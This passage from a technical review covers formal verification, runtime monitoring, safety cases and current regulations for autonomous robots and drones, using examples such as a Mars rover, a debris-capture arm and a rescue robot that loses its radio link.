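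Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, used monitors in this way for a simulated version of NASA's Mars rover. Messages take 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover that makes its own decisions could react much faster. The simulated rover drives between three points and skips any with high radiation. It should not open its arm or mast in strong wind.

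The researchers modelled part of the software in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether code meets conditions written alongside it. They proved that the rover classes a location as "fine" if wind and radiation are both below 5. A reading of −1 from a broken sensor would also satisfy this condition, so the rover might open its mast in a storm even though the proof holds. A monitor therefore checks that both readings are positive and that the rover has classified the location correctly.

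Other tools checked other parts of the rover. One proved that after the decision program orders a drive to a location, it eventually records that the rover is there. Another checked that every command to the wheels, arm or mast eventually gets a result. The methods used on BERT 2 examined the same requirement, so their results could contradict one another. On the rover, each tool covered a different part, so one proof was unlikely to reveal an error in another. The separate checks could also miss problems between the parts. If the wheels slipped in sand, the program might record that the rover had arrived when it was still metres away, and the proof about recording its location would still hold. Cardoso and colleagues left the task of linking the results for future work.

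Writing such monitors by hand can introduce new mistakes. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) avoids this by generating the monitor from the proof. The robot then stays safe even if its control software is unverified, as long as it moves as the proof assumes and receives collision-free routes. The tests took place in simulation. If the robot does not move as assumed, the monitor can detect the mismatch, but the proof no longer guarantees that the robot can stop in time. The fallback therefore needs its own safety margin.

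Engineers can also monitor assumptions about people. If a proof depends on a supervisor answering within 10 seconds, a monitor on the robot can time every answer and slow the robot down after the first late one.

### Requirements that hardware broke

The robot arm for catching space debris met its requirements in simulation but broke two of them on a physical test bed. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022), the arm has to grip a used rocket motor and pull it closer. The two requirements it broke were a pull of 0.3 to 0.5 metres and a grip of 180 newtons. On the test bed, a safety mode in the arm shortened the pull. The gripper's maximum force was exactly 180 newtons, and it did not always reach that.

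The researchers changed the required pull to 0.2 to 0.5 metres and the required grip force to 100 to 180 newtons. This may have been reasonable, because a requirement equal to the gripper's maximum leaves no margin. But relaxing a requirement after a failed test turns the failure into a pass without changing the robot, so the new limits need evidence that they are sufficient. The researchers found the new grip range through experiments. They had also deliberately reduced the force to 40 newtons in one test, and the motor slipped out of the gripper. They based the new minimum pull on similar real cases, which does not show that 0.2 metres is enough for a real capture.

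The study also included a Dafny proof about how the software chooses a grasping point. The hardware problems did not affect this proof, since it does not cover force or pulling distance, but it does show how a model can satisfy a requirement in an unhelpful way. One step removes distant points from the camera's 3D image, and the requirement is that the image must never be empty. To prove this, Farrell and colleagues made the modelled step return the original image whenever it would otherwise remove every point. The arm might then look for a grasping point on an object that is too far away.

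One assumption, that the motor was motionless before the arm touched it, held only because nobody made it move during the tests. In orbit, the robot would have to check this itself. Verification also began late. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* reports that the system was almost complete by then. If the simulator had included the arm's safety mode and the gripper's real force from the start, it could have exposed the problems with both before the hardware tests.

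### Comparisons with a failing link

A search of research preprints found no study that compares a proof, a simulation and an experiment on the same robot while its communication link fails. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* mentions earlier work that modelled message queue overflow and demonstrated it on a real Kobuki robot. That work covered only the communication, not what the robot did as a result. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* tested constant delays in simulation, leaving packet loss and real vehicles for future work.

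*Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* comes closest, because it compares an emulated link with a real one, though without a proof. The researchers measured a connection between two buildings about 200 metres apart and set their network emulator to match it. Commands typically took 8.0 milliseconds over the emulated link and 8.6 over the real one, and video took 12.9 and 16.8. Operators reached the target in all nine attempts on each link, with median times of 96 and 110 seconds. As with BERT 2, much of this agreement comes from calibration. The real link was also very good, so the comparison doesn't test how well the emulator imitates a bad one.

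The main part of that study, in which 16 people made 480 attempts to steer a guidewire, used only emulated links. It exposed two other mismatches. One arose in a condition designed to resemble a satellite link. The researchers set the packet loss to 1 per cent, but the video lost 5.4 per cent of its packets, probably because it needed all of the link's capacity and the queue overflowed as a result. A model that used the 1 per cent setting would have been much too optimistic.

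Success and acceptance also did not match. With 5 per cent packet loss, people reached the target in 28 of 32 attempts, yet all eight clinicians in the study, the intended users, rated the connection unacceptable. The connection would still have met a requirement for 80 per cent success.

Most development teams may have no formal model to compare with simulations or experiments. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a small survey of practitioners, found that simulation-based testing was the most common way to verify autonomous functions, at 20 per cent, and automated analysis of models was the least common, at 3 per cent.

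Researchers could study a failing radio link with a drone that must turn back within five seconds of losing contact. They would record radio outages in one building and use them to calibrate a model and a simulator. They would then measure radio conditions in a second building and publish their predictions before flying the drone there. If the drone turned back later than predicted, its log of received messages would show whether the mistake was in the model of the radio or the model of the drone.

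## Safety cases, standards and approval

Someone has to approve a robot before a fire service sends it into a building with its crews. That person has seldom done the proofs or run the trials, so a safety case presents the evidence to them as an argument that the robot is safe enough for a stated use.

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw such an argument. The diagram starts with a claim at the top, such as "the control system is acceptably safe to operate". A strategy splits the claim into smaller ones, perhaps one for each hazard, until a proof or a test can support each one directly. The diagram also states assumptions. The paper's example assumes that the team has identified every hazard, which no test can confirm.

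### One claim about a failed link

One example of a safety claim is that a tracked robot does not endanger rescuers when the link fails. Once the robot counts the link as lost, it follows the revised lost-link rule described earlier and either returns to base or stops for anyone it detects within three metres.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot detects that the link is lost | Model checking, fault injection | It counts only recent heartbeats | Few tests on real, failing radio links |
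| It detects people near it | Sensor tests with people | Smoke is no thicker than in the tests | People lying under debris |
| With the link lost, it stops within half a second of detecting someone | Model checking, braking tests, a braking monitor | The floor is no more slippery than in the tests | Slopes and loose rubble |
| It does not resume an old order | Model checking, a monitor on the robot | Orders carry correct times | Faulty clocks |
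| Rescuers do not step in front of it too late for it to stop | Exercises with fire crews | Crews behave the same way in an emergency | Few experiments with trained rescuers |

Even if all five smaller claims are true, the robot can still hit someone. In a complete outage, it does not treat the link as lost until three seconds after the last heartbeat. At 1 metre per second, it can drive 3 metres in that time on its last order, towards a rescuer whom the operator has seen but can no longer protect with a stop command. The duty to stop for people begins only once the link counts as lost. An engineer can close this hole by removing that condition:

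`always (throughout[0.5] not clear → stopped)`

The robot now stops near people whether or not the link works, so it can no longer drive alongside a medic to carry equipment. The fire service has to decide whether it can accept this limitation.

Detecting people remains the weakest part of the safety case. Model checking can't help, because the model takes "someone is near" as an input and doesn't include the camera. The claim about returning to base also needs more evidence. Farrell and colleagues describe a French army challenge in which crews work with several robots, and list guarantees for backtracking after a communication loss among its open questions.

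They also ask whether engineers can combine results from different methods into one level of confidence. For parts that rest on counted tests, engineers can calculate a cautious limit. If each of five parts fails in at most 1 in 1,000 link losses, then at most 5 in 1,000 link losses involve any failure, whether or not the failures are independent. But if each part's limit has 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all five limits hold is only 75 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent overall requires 99 per cent for each part, which takes about 4,600 failure-free runs per part instead of 3,000.

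### When an assumption fails in service

If the robot meets a floor more slippery than any in the braking tests, those tests no longer support the claim about stopping, but a printed safety case stays the same. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking the assumptions behind such claims to runtime monitors. When a monitor detects that an assumption has been breached, the software reopens the claim and attaches the log. A claim can also have a confidence score, and it reopens if the score falls below a threshold such as 0.95.

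Each claim also includes an estimate of the cost of renewing its evidence. After a software change or repeated alarms, engineers sort the reopened claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They then decide which evidence to renew first, based on its cost and importance for safety.

Engineers have to choose and verify a response for each monitored assumption before the robot goes into service, because reopening a claim does not protect the rescuer in front of the robot. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect weaker braking but cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions.

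Most of this scheme is still a design. Abeywickrama and colleagues implemented the stage before the robot enters service, and left the monitors and the handling of later changes for future work.

### Generating evidence automatically

One example is a robot that visits four points in a nuclear store, measures radiation and sends the readings to a remote station. A supervising program slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. In both cases it ignores the operator's commands. Researchers modelled this program in RoboChart and proved that it is deterministic and cannot deadlock. The untimed model had only 209 states.

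They also used PRISM to calculate probabilities, such as the chance of finishing the mission. Whenever an engineer saves the file of PRISM properties, a plug-in runs PRISM again and rewrites the matching part of the safety case. It creates one claim for each property and attaches the result. Engineers still link the RoboChart results by hand and add the labels that connect claims to monitors.

This saves copying, but it also passes mistakes straight into the argument. The researchers describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot slow down. In the notation used earlier, their formula is:

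`P(eventually (warning and slow_mode)) ≥ 1`

A robot that ignored nine warnings and slowed down for the tenth would satisfy this property, but a mission with no warnings would violate it. The intended rule is closer to `always (warning → eventually[0,1] slow_mode)`, with the time limit adjusted to suit the store. Someone who reads only the English description next to the result would miss the difference. The published properties also don't cover losing the link to the remote station.

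Yan and colleagues automate more of the process. An engineer enters a requirement in a template, such as "if ever an obstacle is detected, then within 1 time unit its location shall be recorded". The software turns it into a formal assertion for a model checker or a theorem prover (a program that helps construct and check proofs). It then puts the result into the safety case, replacing any earlier result.

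Researchers used software to generate 12 assertions about a mail-delivery robot, a painting robot, an underwater robot and a robot that unscrews laptop screens. For each robot, generating the assertions and inserting the evidence took less than 0.7 seconds. Verification took longer, about 40 seconds for each of eight checks on one requirement for the mail robot. Where other researchers had already written an assertion by hand, the generated version gave the same verdict.

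People still have to fill in the templates, find out why a check failed and review the finished safety case. Yan and colleagues estimate from experience that each template takes 5 to 10 minutes to fill in. Writing an assertion by hand takes 3 to 10 minutes, and updating the safety case another 1 to 2. An expert who can write assertions directly would therefore save little or no time at first. The templates save time when the software changes but the requirements stay the same. With 30 requirements and 20 software versions, automatic updates would save 10 to 20 hours, and nobody could forget one.

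The mail robot also shows why the review matters. Its top claim is that it delivers the mail, and three requirements about its battery and movement support this claim:

- The probability of running out of power at each of eight offices is below 0.5.
- The robot makes more than eight moves on average before running out of power.
- There is at least one course of events in which the robot does not get stuck.

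If a robot almost always ran out of power, and was equally likely to do so at each office, its probability of running out at any given office would be about 0.125. It could meet all three requirements and still leave most of the mail undelivered. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees a complete set of links between claims and evidence, but not that the claims are adequate.

### Rules in force in December 2026

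None of the main robot and drone rules now in force requires a formal proof, but a manufacturer can offer one as part of the evidence that it has dealt with a risk.

ISO 10218-1 is the current standard for makers of industrial robots. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), it excludes airborne and underwater robots, and service robots in places where the public has access. It therefore doesn't cover drones, and it does not fit a tracked rescue robot well because it is written for industrial environments. The main change in the 2025 edition, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, is that it spells out more of the requirements for functional safety, which concerns whether the parts of the control system that protect people work when needed. OEM Magazine adds that the new edition includes cybersecurity requirements and incorporates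 ISO/TS 15066, the source of the distance formula in the ARIAC monitor.

ISO 13482 covers robots that help people outside factories. The 2014 edition applies to personal care robots, as DIN's *Robotics* notes. The revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, deals with physical contact between robots and people and was still a final draft in June 2026. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

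The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to an official note from the Northern Ireland Assembly. The directive requires a machine under wireless control to stop automatically when it no longer receives correct signals. The regulation instead requires that a failed or faulty wireless connection not lead to a hazardous situation. This suits a robot that is holding up a beam, but the manufacturer will have to show which response is safe.

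The regulation also requires, where relevant, that the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine be able to receive information from it remotely and to stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when this supervisory function is inactive. It is unclear how this applies to a robot that drives home during a radio outage, because its supervisor can neither see it nor stop it.

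Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until harmonised standards exist, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the state of science. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The EU's high-risk rules for AI embedded in products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline simplification omnibus packages*.

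In the United States, small commercial drones fly under the Part 107 rule. The pilot must check the control links before take-off and make sure the drone will pose no undue hazard if the pilot loses control for any reason. The rule does not specify what the drone must do when the link is lost. Flights beyond the pilot's sight need a waiver or exemption (AIN, *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line*, 2026). A proposed rule, Part 108, would make such flights routine below 400 feet for drones of up to 1,320 pounds. Manufacturers would show compliance through industry standards accepted by the aviation regulator, the FAA (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025). The FAA sent the final text for White House review on 10 July (Harrison, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, 2026), and it was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, *FAA Approaches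 December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

European rules are more specific about the drone itself. Regulation 2019/945 requires several classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or, if that fails, to end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on others. If a drone flies back towards an old take-off point, its path is predictable only to someone who knows which point it has stored.

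### Software updates and learned components

A safety case applies to one version of a robot, but the manufacturer may later change the software. Under the Machinery Regulation, some changes require a full new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the rules. This applies if the original manufacturer did not foresee the change and it affects compliance with the safety requirements, for example by creating a new hazard. According to Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*, whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A fire brigade that installs its own navigation software could therefore become legally responsible for the robot.

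Some updates invalidate only part of the evidence. Suppose the manufacturer of the tracked robot retrains the neural network that detects people. The proof that the robot stops after a detection still holds, because it applies to any detector. The old detection tests are no longer valid. The exercises with fire crews may not be valid either, because people might behave differently if the robot now stops more often.

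Replacing the detection tests takes a lot of data. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the new network misses fewer than one person in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. Releasing a new version every month would therefore require about 36,000 encounters a year. Developers can replay recorded encounters, but a good score is much weaker evidence if they also used those recordings to train the network or to choose between versions.

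The surroundings can also change while the software stays the same. Farrell and colleagues give the example of people carrying umbrellas, who may be rare in the training data. They also describe a system that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. The consequences of an error matter as much as its frequency. For example, confusing a give-way sign with a stop sign is much less serious than confusing it with a 30 mph sign. A single accuracy figure in a safety case would not show this difference.

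Some robots also learn during use, so their behaviour can change without anyone installing an update. Leahy and colleagues suggest that such a robot should work out how much a change has weakened its original verification, and warn its users. More ambitiously, it could run new simulations and update its own verification. Engineers would then have to verify the program that does this.

### Whether formal evidence earns its cost

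Supporters of formal methods stress that these methods can find failures that testing is unlikely to find. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of rare orders of events in programs that run at the same time. Critics can object that formal methods require experts and time, and that the model differs from the robot.

Practitioners seem to have found the cost too high, at least in the past. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, the survey mentioned earlier, found that few teams used automated analysis of models. Its data are from 2019, so it provides little evidence about current practice or tools such as Yan's.

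Much of the effort goes into deciding what a requirement means. In the study of the dressing robot, work on 146 requirements took ten weeks. At 5 to 10 minutes each, filling in templates for all of them would take 12 to 24 hours. This is only a rough comparison because the tools and tasks differ, but it suggests that clarifying the requirements took far longer than typing them in. Meaningful tests also require engineers to make vague words precise, so not all ten weeks should be attributed to formal methods.

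Farrell and colleagues are cautious, although many of the workshop's participants specialise in formal methods. They recommend asking which questions formal methods can answer best, and suggest that AI may sometimes belong only in parts of a system that are not safety-critical. They also warn that engineers can restrict a robot so much that it is safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous.

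In the rescue robot, formal methods are most useful for the small program that handles lost links and stop commands. The program has few states, its errors can injure people, and testers cannot try every pattern of lost messages. Proof is much less useful for detecting people in smoke, because engineers cannot yet define exactly what a correct detection is. Money for that part is better spent on sensor tests.

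Farrell and colleagues' roadmap, based on discussions in June 2024, suggests slow progress. They want shared benchmark cases, common terminology, scoring methods and templates for presenting evidence within ten years. Their goals for 10 to 20 years are reusable patterns for safety cases, verification tools that work together, and languages for writing contracts between components. They place self-verifying robots and broad acceptance by regulators more than 20 years away. Some items may arrive sooner, since Yan and colleagues already use a reusable pattern to attach evidence to claims.

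Until shared templates exist, each reviewer has to decide how much to rely on a proof. It would help if manufacturers submitted each proof with a list of its assumptions and the test or monitor that supports each one. Even a reviewer who doesn't know temporal logic could then notice, for example, that nobody has tested the brakes on a wet floor.
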